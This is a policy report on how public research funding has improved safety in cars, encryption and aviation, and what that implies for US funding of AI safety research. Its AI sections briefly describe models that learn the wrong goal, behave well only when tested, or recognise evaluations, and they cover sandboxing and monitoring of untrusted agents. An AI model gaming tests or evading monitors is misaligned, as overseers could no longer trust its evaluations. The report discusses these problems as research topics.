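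Early airbags killed small children mainly because they inflated too hard, rather than because a sensor was faulty. They inflated that hard because federal tests required them to protect an adult man without a seat belt in a 30 mph crash. In 1997 regulators allowed car makers to use weaker airbags. A rule in 2000 led to systems that detect a small passenger and make the airbag inflate more gently or not at all.

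Deaths caused by airbags amount to less than 1% of the 50,457 lives that NHTSA says airbags had saved by 2017. But the risk fell mostly on people who gained little from airbags. NHTSA counts lives saved only among people aged 13 and over, so its total doesn't subtract the children killed by airbags.

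## When does public research money make a technology safer?

Public research money seems to make a technology safer mainly when a regulator or standards body can require companies to use the results, or at least give them a good reason to. Encryption and airbag sensors roughly fit this pattern, but two successes can't establish it. A federally backed sensor for detecting drunk drivers has had both research funding and a legal mandate, but after 18 years no car maker sells a car with one.

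| | Encryption | Airbag crash sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's purpose | General computer science for RSA; a secure federal standard for AES | General research on microscopic devices; missile defence |
| Years from grant to wide use | About 20 for RSA; about 13 for AES | About 15 for the Berkeley technique; about 10 for the missile-defence sensor |
| Private spending | Total unknown | More than $100 million by Analog Devices alone |
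| What created demand | The World Wide Web, and federal agencies' need for approved ciphers | The 1991 law requiring airbags |
| Who set the standard | NIST | Congress required airbags, and car makers chose the sensor |

The time spans are rough. The 13 years for AES, for example, run from 1997, when NIST called for entries, to 2010, the average year in which private companies in the NIST survey first adopted AES.

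### What the two cases share

In both cases the government did more than pay for research. Buyers knew which cipher to trust once NIST chose AES, and sensor makers could expect millions of customers because of the airbag law. RSA fits less well, because it spread when people began shopping on the internet, without a law requiring it. A mandate is one way to create demand, but it isn't necessary when people already want the technology.

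Much of the research money also had another aim. This doesn't show that governments should fund general science alone, because safety research can be the better investment even when general research produces most safety advances. Suppose a government spends 100 times as much on general research as on safety research, and a dollar of general research is a tenth as likely to produce a safety advance. General research would still produce 10 of every 11 safety advances.

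The grants probably just brought encryption and airbags forward by some years, so they account for only part of the value of these technologies.

### The trouble with famous successes

People cite encryption and airbag sensors because they succeeded. Those defending a research budget rarely mention grants that led nowhere, so well-known examples are weak evidence of how often public research succeeds.

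Judging research funding by its successes alone can be misleading. Suppose an agency gives $1 million to each of 100 projects. One produces benefits worth $50 million and the other 99 produce nothing. Someone who studies only the successful project will find that it returned 50 times its cost, but the agency lost half its money overall.

Careful evaluation of a single programme doesn't solve this problem because, as Clancy warns in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, its results may not represent public research as a whole. NIST has at least evaluated many of its programmes, and Leech and colleagues mention scores of these studies, including an earlier one of DES. But the AES study became well known because its headline number was so large.

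The same bias affects the features in the table. Even if every success involved a standard or a mandate, perhaps most failures did too, and then these features would not explain the successes. Checking this requires looking at cases that had these features and failed.

### A mandate for a sensor that wasn't ready

The Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) is the best such case because it resembles the airbag sensor in many ways. It began in 2008 as a safety partnership between NHTSA, the road-safety agency, and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit that represents car makers.

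DADSS is developing two sensors. One shines infrared light into the driver's fingertip and estimates the alcohol in the tissue. The other samples the air near the driver and measures both alcohol and carbon dioxide. Cabin air dilutes the two gases in a person's breath by about the same amount, so if the sample contains a tenth of the carbon dioxide found in undiluted breath, the sensor multiplies its alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading by ten.

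The partners had spent $70.2 million by the end of FY2022, including $14.9 million from the car industry, according to NHTSA's 2023 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. *Additional Comments to the Federal Register* (2024), by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), puts funding from 2008 to 2025 at $148.6 million.

| Source of money | 2008 to 2025, by MADD's count | Share |
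|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $99.2 million | 67% |
| State of Virginia | $34.5 million | 23% |
| Car industry, through the coalition | $14.9 million | 10% |

MADD's total is uncertain. It includes $45 million that the 2021 infrastructure law provided for 2022 to 2025, which MADD divided evenly between the years without knowing how much NHTSA had spent. It also has no figure for the coalition's contributions after FY2022. NHTSA's total seems to leave out Virginia's money.

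DADSS is a small programme on either count. Levine, in *Overview of DOT R&D Activities*, reports that it receives $11 million a year in federal funding, while private companies spent $52.6 billion on vehicle and aircraft research in 2018, nearly 5,000 times as much. Analog Devices probably invested several times more in its airbag sensor than the whole car industry has put into DADSS. But companies have also done some work of their own, since MADD found relevant patents from Ford, General Motors, Honda and many of their suppliers.

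In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver over the usual legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. According to MADD, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that a system like DADSS would save more than 10,000 lives a year once every car had one. That is more than three times the number of lives NHTSA estimates frontal airbags saved in 2017.

In Section 24220 of the November 2021 infrastructure law, Congress directed the Transportation Department to issue a rule within three years requiring new cars to have a system that detects impaired drivers and stops or limits the car. The system must be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

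The deadline of 15 November 2024 "passed without action", Dingell and Lujan (2025) complained in their *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*. NHTSA had asked for public comments in January 2024, but by late October 2026 it still hadn't formally proposed a rule, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). The agency's latest report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives no date for one.

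NHTSA and the campaigners disagree about whether the technology is ready. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2025) points out that car makers received a design for the breath sensor in 2025, a year later than planned. But NHTSA wrote in February 2026 that the sensors weren't ready for cars sold to the public, and that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit. NHTSA's account is more convincing, since a design is several steps from a reliable product. The airbag chip also worked in principle years before Analog Devices could make it cheaply.

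### Why the alcohol sensor is harder

A sensor that acts on every trip has to be extraordinarily accurate. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. With 99.9% accuracy, a sensor would be wrong on 0.1% of them, or 227 million trips. (NHTSA's own estimate for this level of accuracy is only millions to tens of millions of errors. The agency doesn't explain the difference.)

Most of the errors would affect sober drivers, because most drivers are sober. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million trips by alcohol-impaired drivers in 2020. The sensor would correctly stop nearly all of those, but it would also stop about 227 million sober trips, so almost two thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. In practice the errors would probably cluster among people just below the limit, and the sensor would be much less likely to stop someone who had drunk nothing. But NHTSA knows of no technology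 for which anyone claims close to 99.9% accuracy.

Crashes are easier to detect than drunk drivers because they look very different from ordinary driving. An airbag fires only when a crash happens, while an in-car alcohol sensor must distinguish a blood alcohol level of 0.07% from one of 0.09% before the car moves.

NHTSA also needs a test with a clear pass or fail result, because the law on car-safety standards requires objective tests. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has the sensor, so the agency can't properly study how a whole car affects the readings. Meanwhile, companies have less reason to perfect the sensor until they know what the rule will require.

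Cost may be another obstacle. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that the breath sensor will initially cost $150 to $200. At that price, fitting it to 15 million vehicles a year would cost $2.25 billion to $3 billion. Many buyers also don't want a device that might stop them from driving home.

Companies also can't be sure that the mandate will last. The House rejected an attempt to block its funding in January 2026, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. Representatives Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, then proposed repealing it. Regulators can also delay finished rules. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving car makers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. Perez (2026) reports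 in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency's head said the technology hadn't progressed as much as expected.

Eighteen years isn't unusually long by the standards of RSA or the Berkeley technique, so DADSS may yet succeed. But the delay suggests that timing matters, because a mandate can't by itself make a sensor accurate. When Congress required airbags in 1991, car makers were already selling cars with them. NIST chose AES from 15 ciphers that people could test. The 2021 law required a device that nobody could buy.

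### Wind shear

Aviation has a more encouraging example of research aimed at safety from the start, in its work on wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. The most dangerous kind for an airliner is a microburst, a column of air that falls out of a storm and spreads in all directions when it reaches the ground. A plane flying through one first meets a headwind, which adds lift, and then a tailwind, which reduces it when the plane may be only a few hundred feet up.

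In August 1985 a microburst brought down Delta Air Lines Flight 191 near Dallas, killing 137 people. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a joint research programme the following year. One of its most useful products was a number, the F-factor, that measures how dangerous wind shear is to a plane:

F = (rate of change of tailwind ÷ g) − (upward wind speed ÷ airspeed)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For example, a plane might fly at 75 metres per second through a microburst where a 10-metre-per-second headwind becomes an equal tailwind over one kilometre. The plane crosses that kilometre in about 13.3 seconds, so the wind changes by 20 ÷ 13.3, or 1.5 metres per second every second. Dividing by g gives 0.15. If the air is also sinking at 3 metres per second, the second term adds 3 ÷ 75, or 0.04, for a total of 0.19. The plane therefore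 loses as much climbing ability as it would need to climb a 19% slope, more than many airliners can spare.

NASA then had to show that a plane could detect the danger ahead of it. In 1991 and 1992 its crews flew a Boeing 737 into microbursts in Florida and Colorado. The most practical instrument was Doppler radar, which measures how fast raindrops are moving from the change in the frequency of their echoes. Airlines began using commercial versions in 1994.

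In 1988, before the new radar was ready, the FAA issued a rule requiring airliners to carry wind-shear equipment. Unlike the 2021 alcohol law, the rule could be met with an existing device, a simpler system that warned pilots once they were in wind shear. Some airlines got extra time to install forward-looking equipment instead, so the rule also created demand for better technology.

Fatal wind-shear crashes of American airliners have since become very rare. The radar isn't the only reason, because airlines also trained pilots to avoid microbursts and airports installed their own detectors. Like the other cases, this one is a famous success, so it has the same selection problem. But it at least shows that governments can make a technology safer without relying on accidental discoveries.

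Road safety has never had an agency like NASA. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for Transportation (400) R&D and R&D plant* lists $123 million for NHTSA's research in FY2025, against $560 million for the FAA's and $764 million for NASA's aeronautics research. Much of the aviation money goes to work other than safety, but NASA could supply its own aircraft, pilots and engineers, while DADSS has to persuade car makers to take part.

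### What the statistics show

Economists have tried to avoid the selection problem by studying large numbers of grants or whole budgets, including the failures. But governments tend to fund promising fields, which might have done well anyway, so the best studies look for changes in funding that had little to do with how promising the research was.

Quirks in how NIH, the medical research agency, reviews applications sometimes give one area of research more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used these differences to estimate how public funding affects patenting. They traced grants to the resulting scientific papers and then to company patents that built on that research. An extra $10 million from NIH led to 2.3 more private patents, or one for about every $4.3 million.

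Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, found that public research money attracted private money instead of replacing it. A 10% increase in government funding led to roughly 5% more privately funded research. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Defence research spending tends to rise and fall for political and military reasons, so they used predicted changes in it to separate the effect of government money from the effect of how promising a field was.

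*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) is the broadest study. They reviewed every major change in research appropriations at five federal agencies since the Second World War and used the historical record to find those that didn't simply reflect the state of the economy. They then tracked American productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

Non-defence research clearly raised productivity, but the effect became statistically strong only after eight to 15 years. The estimated return was between 140% and 210%. A figure in that range follows from the estimate that 1% more non-defence research capital, the accumulated value of past research, directly raises output by about 0.06%. That capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, so 1% of it equalled 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so each extra dollar of research capital added around $1.50 to output every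 year, a return of about 150%.

This return is huge, but its exact size is uncertain. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* put it at 150% to 300%. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* finds that estimates this high broadly agree with other evidence on research spending. It also projects that the increases in research funding authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act, if Congress had fully funded them, would have raised American productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more.

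The evidence on defence research is less consistent. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that it raised American productivity within 15 years, perhaps because much of it is secret or goes into developing particular weapons. Moretti and colleagues were more optimistic, but they studied individual industries and firms in different countries. The missile-defence sensor that ended up in cars may be a kind of spillover that happens too rarely to show up in national statistics.

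None of these studies measures safety. A patent for a safer car counts the same as one for a faster car. Productivity is an even worse measure of safety, because it compares the economy's output with the labour and capital used to produce it, and saving a child with an airbag barely changes either. Someone who used Fieldhouse and Mertens's method to judge DADSS would probably conclude that it was worthless even if it saved 10,000 people a year.

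Public research could bring high economic returns while making a technology more dangerous. If it made AI systems much more capable and only slightly safer, companies would file more patents and productivity would rise. The extra private research that Moretti and colleagues found might also go to capabilities. These studies are good evidence that governments underinvest in research generally, but they don't show whether the next dollar should go to safety.

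### Does the comparison work for AI?

The most obvious difference is that AI is changing faster. If AI safety research took eight to 15 years to become useful, grants made in 2026 would start to help between 2034 and 2041. ChatGPT is only four years old, and a method designed for today's models could be obsolete long before then.

But the lag may be much shorter for AI. Analog Devices needed a factory and a decade of losses to make its sensor profitable, while an AI company can put a new training method into its next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback went from a research idea in 2017 to a standard part of building chatbots in about five years. Some research also outlasts the technology it was designed for. People still use RSA, for example, though computers have changed greatly since its invention. This is a reason for public funders to favour basic theory and methods of measurement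 over fixes for particular models.

Access to the technology is a bigger problem. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than pen and paper, and anyone could test the AES entries. The most advanced AI models belong to private companies, which decide who may study them and how closely. Many experiments also need a lot of computing power. The average grant from Britain's Alignment Project, about £450,000, would cover Anthropic's computing costs for roughly eight minutes. Researchers can learn a lot from smaller models and ones anyone can download, but they can't be sure the results apply to the largest models.

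AI safety also lacks an agreed measure. Engineers can state the length of an encryption key or calculate an F-factor, and a regulator can then write a rule around it. Researchers have plenty of AI safety tests, but scores on many of them mostly reflect general capability. Even with an agreed measure, writing a rule could be hard. A blood alcohol level of 0.08 has a clear definition, but NHTSA still hasn't settled on a test for the DADSS sensor.

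Choosing a measure too early can also do harm, as when a federal crash test made early airbags dangerous to children. An AI company required to pass a badly chosen test might make its models better at the test but worse in ways nobody was measuring.

Finally, some AI failures may be much harder to see than a crash. NHTSA can count deaths and compare cars with and without airbags. The comparison with cars works fairly well for the many AI failures that are visible, such as a false answer or an agent that deletes the wrong files, but badly for a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it. The closer precedent for such a model is Dual_EC_DRBG, the weakened encryption standard. NIST did not warn people against using it until six years after researchers had pointed out the possible back door.

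## Will existing federal programmes produce AI safety research by themselves?

Existing programmes will probably produce some AI safety research, mostly on problems that matter to defence and intelligence agencies. They are unlikely to pay for much long-term theory, or for research on harms that no agency or company feels responsible for. Three national research plans since 2016 have called for work on AI safety, but there is little sign that they changed what agencies funded. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main AI strategy, has led to a more promising programme called AI Forge, though the programme's website lists no projects under way.

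### Why a new programme might be unnecessary

General AI research sometimes makes AI safer by accident, much as missile-defence research led to an airbag sensor. Congress has also tried to bring this about deliberately through the National AI Initiative Act, enacted in January 2021. The Act requires federally backed institutes that apply AI to a field such as health or farming to also study the ethical, safety and security questions AI raises in that field (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). But it doesn't seem to set a minimum amount of this research, so an institute could probably comply with one small project.

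White House officials regularly name safety subjects as research priorities. The NSTC lists the security and resilience of AI systems as one of six focus areas for federal AI research, and this area includes work on making models easier to interpret, control and steer. In a September 2025 memo, the White House told agencies to prioritise similar research in FY2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The memo carries more weight than most strategy documents because Russell Vought, who co-wrote it, runs the White House budget office, which reviews agencies' requests before Congress sees them.

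Agencies could also act without waiting for Congress. FAS suggests that they move 5% to 10% of their AI research money to assurance and security. That would be $210 million to $420 million a year, based on the FY2025 total of about $4.2 billion, or at least six times what the visible safety programmes receive. Agencies already have the legal tools, including prize competitions, flexible contracts and small, fast NSF grants.

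NIST has even more freedom to reallocate money. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of the $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories. The think tank estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, about 11% of that flexible money.

Agencies can still start large programmes when they want to. In 2026, NSF launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative to fund ambitious scientific research (Ruiz, 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*). That year, the president was asking Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

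So agencies could pay for much more safety research, but they won't necessarily do it. In FY2025 NIST left $12.8 million of its AI appropriation uncommitted, although it had the legal authority to spend the money on safety research. That was more than the $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI the following year.

### What the national research plans changed

The Obama administration published the first national AI research plan in 2016, and the first Trump administration and the Biden administration updated it in 2019 and May 2023. All three plans made the safety and security of AI systems one of their main strategies, and the 2016 plan already discussed how to keep very advanced future systems in line with human values. The 2019 update added partnerships with companies, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019),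 and the 2023 update added international cooperation.

If these plans had steered grants towards safety, safety's share of NSF's AI funding should have risen, but FAS found no clear trend between FY2018 and FY2022. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence that the plans didn't have that effect. FAS also had no figures from before 2016, so the first plan could have raised the share before the count began. However, NSF didn't start its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme until 2023, seven years after the first plan.

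A national plan has little effect on grants because it comes with no money and reviewers don't have to follow it. NSF's reviewers compare the applications submitted to a particular call. If the call is for machine learning in general, a proposal on misaligned goals competes with proposals for faster training methods, and the reviewers can choose the latter without contradicting any plan. A plan affects grants only if someone at the agency writes a call for safety research and finds the money for it.

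The research plan also changes with presidents. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), a think tank's submission to the White House, points out that the plan has always reflected the priorities of the administration in power. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the Biden plan, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). ITIF wanted the new plan to make "unlocking AI" its guiding goal.

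The new plan still doesn't seem to have appeared 19 months after that request. The administration promised it again in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), and Zhang (2025) reports that interpretability, control and robustness were to be among the new plan's priorities. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reports that the White House science office still had to produce an AI plan in August 2026, which is probably this one.

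The delay may not matter much for budgets, because the White House has already set research priorities for FY2028 in a separate memorandum, which its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) refers to. But researchers still don't know what the government wants from AI safety research over the next three to five years, the period the plan is supposed to cover.

### What came of the AI Action Plan

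The Action Plan makes more specific promises than the research plans did, but none is binding. The Institute for Progress notes that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall".

The most thorough public check is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, of all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public step on seven, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. The auditors couldn't verify anything on the other 33. They found more progress where a department could meet a recommendation by publishing a document than where it needed an appropriation, which is a bad sign for research because it needs money every year.

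Federal programmes have done best at evaluation. CAISI has published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These studies are useful and show that CAISI can test models regularly. But all three models are Chinese, which gave the administration reasons to test them that have little to do with AI safety. The Wilson Center also found no public record of how agencies use the results.

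Other agencies mostly responded to the plan by funding the use of AI. NSF first announced new institutes for basic AI research and for applications in fields such as health and education, according to *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*. It later announced a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The Energy Department has moved fastest. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year of the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science.

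### AI Forge

The Action Plan's main promise on safety research was a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with help from CAISI and NSF. AI Forge is that programme, and DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), makes the usual economic case for public funding.

DARPA and its partners chose 15 research challenges, partly at a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Many of the challenges are safety research by any definition. DARPA uses "AI control" broadly to mean methods that make a system reliably do what people intend, so the term includes a good deal of alignment research.

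One challenge is that models can learn the wrong goal in training. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) gives a well-known example. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. DARPA wants models that notice when they are outside their competence and ask a person for help.

DARPA also wants secure sandboxes, or restricted environments, for AI agents that may not be trustworthy. Because checking every action before an agent takes it would be too slow, researchers could require advance approval only for high-stakes actions, then monitor the rest or check a sample of them afterwards.

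Another challenge is to design tests that capable agents can't game by recognising that they are being tested. This is already a practical problem. CNAS reports that on some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for the previous version.

AI Forge closely resembles an FAS proposal for a consortium led by DARPA and NSF, in which AI companies would provide models and computing and universities would do the research. AI Forge is the best evidence for the view that existing programmes will produce safety research by themselves, because the agencies seem to have set it up without a new law. It could also ease one of the biggest problems for academic researchers, since DARPA promises them access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power.

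DARPA doesn't seem to have published a total budget for AI Forge. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, apparently for each project. This covers staff and overheads but not computing. An earlier post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more.

If DARPA funded one project at the $1.5 million cap for each of the 15 challenges, a round would cost $22.5 million. DARPA expects to invite applications about every six months, so two such rounds a year would cost $45 million. That would be more than twice what NSF's dedicated programmes received at their peak, but only about 1% of federal AI research money.

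So far there is no public sign of any awards. DARPA asked universities for information on 1 June 2026 and gave them three weeks to reply. Nearly 130 responded, which suggests that plenty of researchers want to do this work. The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the company has posted challenges for a second round that include AI assurance. The platform lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the official programme page, names no winners either, though DARPA may have chosen winners without announcing them. Taking 16 months to get from a White House recommendation to a first award wouldn't be unusually slow for a government research programme, though it is slow compared with the Genesis Mission.

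The rules will also limit what AI Forge can produce. Each project lasts 12 months, which suits a team that already has a promising method better than one starting on a hard theoretical problem. Each university may submit only one application per round, even if it has several strong safety groups. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Independent non-profits, which do a lot of AI safety research, can be partners at most.

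### How much authorized money arrives

People who doubt that existing programmes are enough often point out that Congress authorizes much more research than it funds. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act authorized an average of about $16 billion a year for NSF, but Congress provided $8.75 billion for FY2026, a little over half that average.

The record for AI research is more mixed. The table compares the amounts the National AI Initiative Act authorized for FY2025, as Peterson reports them, with NSTC's estimates of each agency's AI research budget that year.

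| Agency | Authorized for FY2025 | Estimated AI research budget, FY2025 | Share of authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $1,060 million | $890 million | 84% |
| Energy Department | $262 million | $646 million | 246% |
| NIST | $93 million | $56 million | 60% |
| **Total** | **$1,415 million** | **$1,592 million** | **112%** |

Together the three agencies had more money for AI research than the act suggested. But all the excess was at the Energy Department, whose job under the act includes upgrading supercomputers for AI. The largest percentage shortfall was at NIST, the agency the act made responsible for standards and for reducing risks to safety, privacy and security.

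These comparisons are rough, since NSTC may count research that Congress didn't have in mind when it wrote the act. NSF's total also varies by source. NSF says on its web page *Super Intelligence* that it invests over $700 million a year in AI, which would be about two thirds of the authorized amount.

Congress can also match an authorization. The act suggested $868 million for NSF in FY2021, and Congress allowed the agency to spend up to that amount on AI, but NSF could decide how much of it to spend on safety.

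### The September accord and bills before Congress

The White House's biggest AI safety initiative of 2026 doesn't seem to include any research money. On 29 September the president and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies will presumably pay for this themselves. Some of the new teams may do research, but they will be free to keep it secret.

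The president signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day. NSF mentions the order only to explain why it is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Anyone who repeats the FAS count will therefore need to add "super intelligence" as a search term. The order couldn't have provided new research money, though the president could have told agencies to redirect some of their existing funds.

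Several bills in Congress would help safety research indirectly:

- The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would establish CAISI in law and authorize money for it.
- The EPIC Act would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI. This would bring in private money but wouldn't replace appropriations, as the Institute for Progress acknowledges.
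- The VET AI Act, a bipartisan proposal, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems. It is about assurance, but it isn't a grant programme.
- A renewed National AI Initiative Act could authorize new sums for research, since the old ones ran only to FY2025. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) shows that the committee was considering this in January.

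None of these would guarantee any money. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the EPIC Act already has once.

The FY2026 defence law may do more. According to CNAS, it requires the Defense Department to develop a standard method for assessing AI models, and intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. These requirements are not research grants, but someone will have to invent tests good enough to meet them, so the law could create demand for assurance research, as the airbag mandate did for crash sensors.

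### What existing programmes are likely to fund

Research is most likely to get federal money when it helps an agency do its job. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the programmes described above, not agency forecasts.

| Kind of research | Most likely funder | Chance of steady funding |
|---|---|---|
| Defending AI systems against hostile inputs and tampering | DARPA and other defence agencies | Good |
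| Testing new models for dangerous abilities and security flaws | CAISI | Good, but on a small budget |
| Interpreting and controlling AI agents | AI Forge | Fair, in one-year projects |
| Proving that a system meets a specification | DARPA | Fair |
| Theory of how training produces misaligned goals | NSF's general programmes | Poor |
| Failures caused by many AI agents interacting in civilian life | None with clear responsibility | Poor |

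Existing federal programmes are fairly likely to produce research on proofs because DARPA keeps returning to the subject. In February 2026 the agency invited proposals for CLARA, a programme on AI whose reasoning people can formally verify (Almeida, 2026, *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works*).

Long-term theory depends mostly on NSF, where its funding prospects are getting worse. The president has asked Congress to cut NSF's computing directorate by 63%, and even a much smaller cut would make it harder to start anything new. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, Scientific American reported. Moving 5% of AI research money to safety is much easier when the total is growing, because nobody has to lose a grant. For now, some American theorists are getting funding from abroad, including Ben Van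 Roy at Stanford, whose work on catastrophic misalignment has a grant from the British-led Alignment Project.

Relying on defence agencies is also risky, because the Defense Department may lose interest in alignment research that slows down the use of AI. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

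Military research may also be only partly useful to everyone else. CNAS points out that a national security model must keep secrets from some users and may have to help deceive an enemy, while developers usually train civilian models to be open and honest. Sandboxes and methods for interpreting models should transfer more easily, and AI Forge expects its researchers to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so anyone could use them.

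But licensing can only share research that someone has already done. Failures that arise when many AI agents interact could start in online shopping or banking, outside any military setting, and no existing federal programme seems to be responsible for studying them.

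## Would a much larger public programme be worth its cost?

A much larger public programme would probably be worth its cost if AI failures do tens of billions of dollars of damage a year. There is a good case for spending a few hundred million dollars more a year on research, but a weaker one for spending $10 billion quickly, because the field doesn't have enough researchers to use that much well. The answer depends heavily on the amount of damage, which nobody seems to have measured.

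### From $40 million to $10 billion

The largest recent figure is $10 billion, from a scenario the research institute RAND published in March 2026. According to *Realitätsprüfung einer großen nationalen F&E-Investition in KI-Vertrauenswürdigkeit, Sicherheit und Schutz* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page, RAND examined whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI would make sense under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

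In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, Carchidi (2026) asks for $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from data with explicit rules and logic. Carchidi argues that today's most capable models can't guarantee accurate answers, or even the same answer twice, so they aren't fit for uses where a failure could injure someone. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, several of Waymo's self-driving cars froze in the street when the traffic lights went out.

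Existing federal bodies would coordinate the $1.5 billion. NSF would also put $80 million to $100 million into a new institute, four or five times what TRAILS received. The plan's weakness is that it relies on one technical approach. If developers find another way to make ordinary neural networks reliable, much of the money will have gone to the wrong subject.

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to receive $84 million a year, more than five times its current budget. It also priced a limited version at $26 million, close to the president's request for FY2027, which would cover basic tests on new models. With the full $84 million, CAISI could test more models more often and help set up a network through which banks and utilities warn one another about AI-enabled attacks. Little of the money would reach outside researchers, since the institute budgets contracts and grants at 10% of the cost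 of staff and overheads, or about $7 million a year.

To match Britain's AI Security Institute as a share of government spending, the US would have to spend roughly $320 million a year, almost four times the proposed $84 million. This assumes £60 million a year for the British institute, out of public spending of about £1.3 trillion, and US federal spending of about $7 trillion. The Institute for Progress uses the same comparison to show that $84 million is modest, but its estimate of $850 million a year looks too high.

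FAS proposes a fellowship costing about $40 million a year. It would support doctoral students and recent graduates, and hire other researchers for fixed terms to award small grants. The $40 million covers those grants but not the research consortium FAS also recommends, for which it gives no cost.

| Proposal | Sum | Main recipients | Mechanism | Approximate cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's scenario | $10 billion | Research on trustworthy AI | Major national research investment | $1 billion, if spread over ten years |
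| Carchidi | $1.5 billion over five years | Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI | Coordinated spending by several agencies | $300 million |
| Institute for Progress | $84 million a year | CAISI | Mainly a larger appropriation | $84 million |
| FAS | $40 million a year | Early-career researchers | Fellowships and fast grants | $40 million |

The three smaller proposals, with Carchidi's NSF institute, would cost about $440 million a year, or about a tenth of the federal AI research budget.

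### How much would the research have to achieve?

An ordinary cost-benefit study needs an estimate of how well the research will work, which nobody has. A break-even analysis, the method RAND used, works backwards from the cost. It asks how much harm the research would have to prevent to pay for itself, and leaves readers to judge whether that much is believable. In its simplest form:

break-even reduction = programme cost ÷ (annual damage × years of benefit)

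If AI failures cost $50 billion a year, preventing 2% of that would save $1 billion a year, and a $10 billion programme would pay for itself in ten years. The table shows the ten-year savings under other assumptions.

| Annual damage from AI failures | Research prevents 0.5% | Research prevents 2% | Research prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
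| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

If damage is $5 billion a year, the research would have to prevent 20% of it to repay $10 billion, and expecting that much seems very optimistic. If damage is $200 billion a year, preventing 0.5% would be enough.

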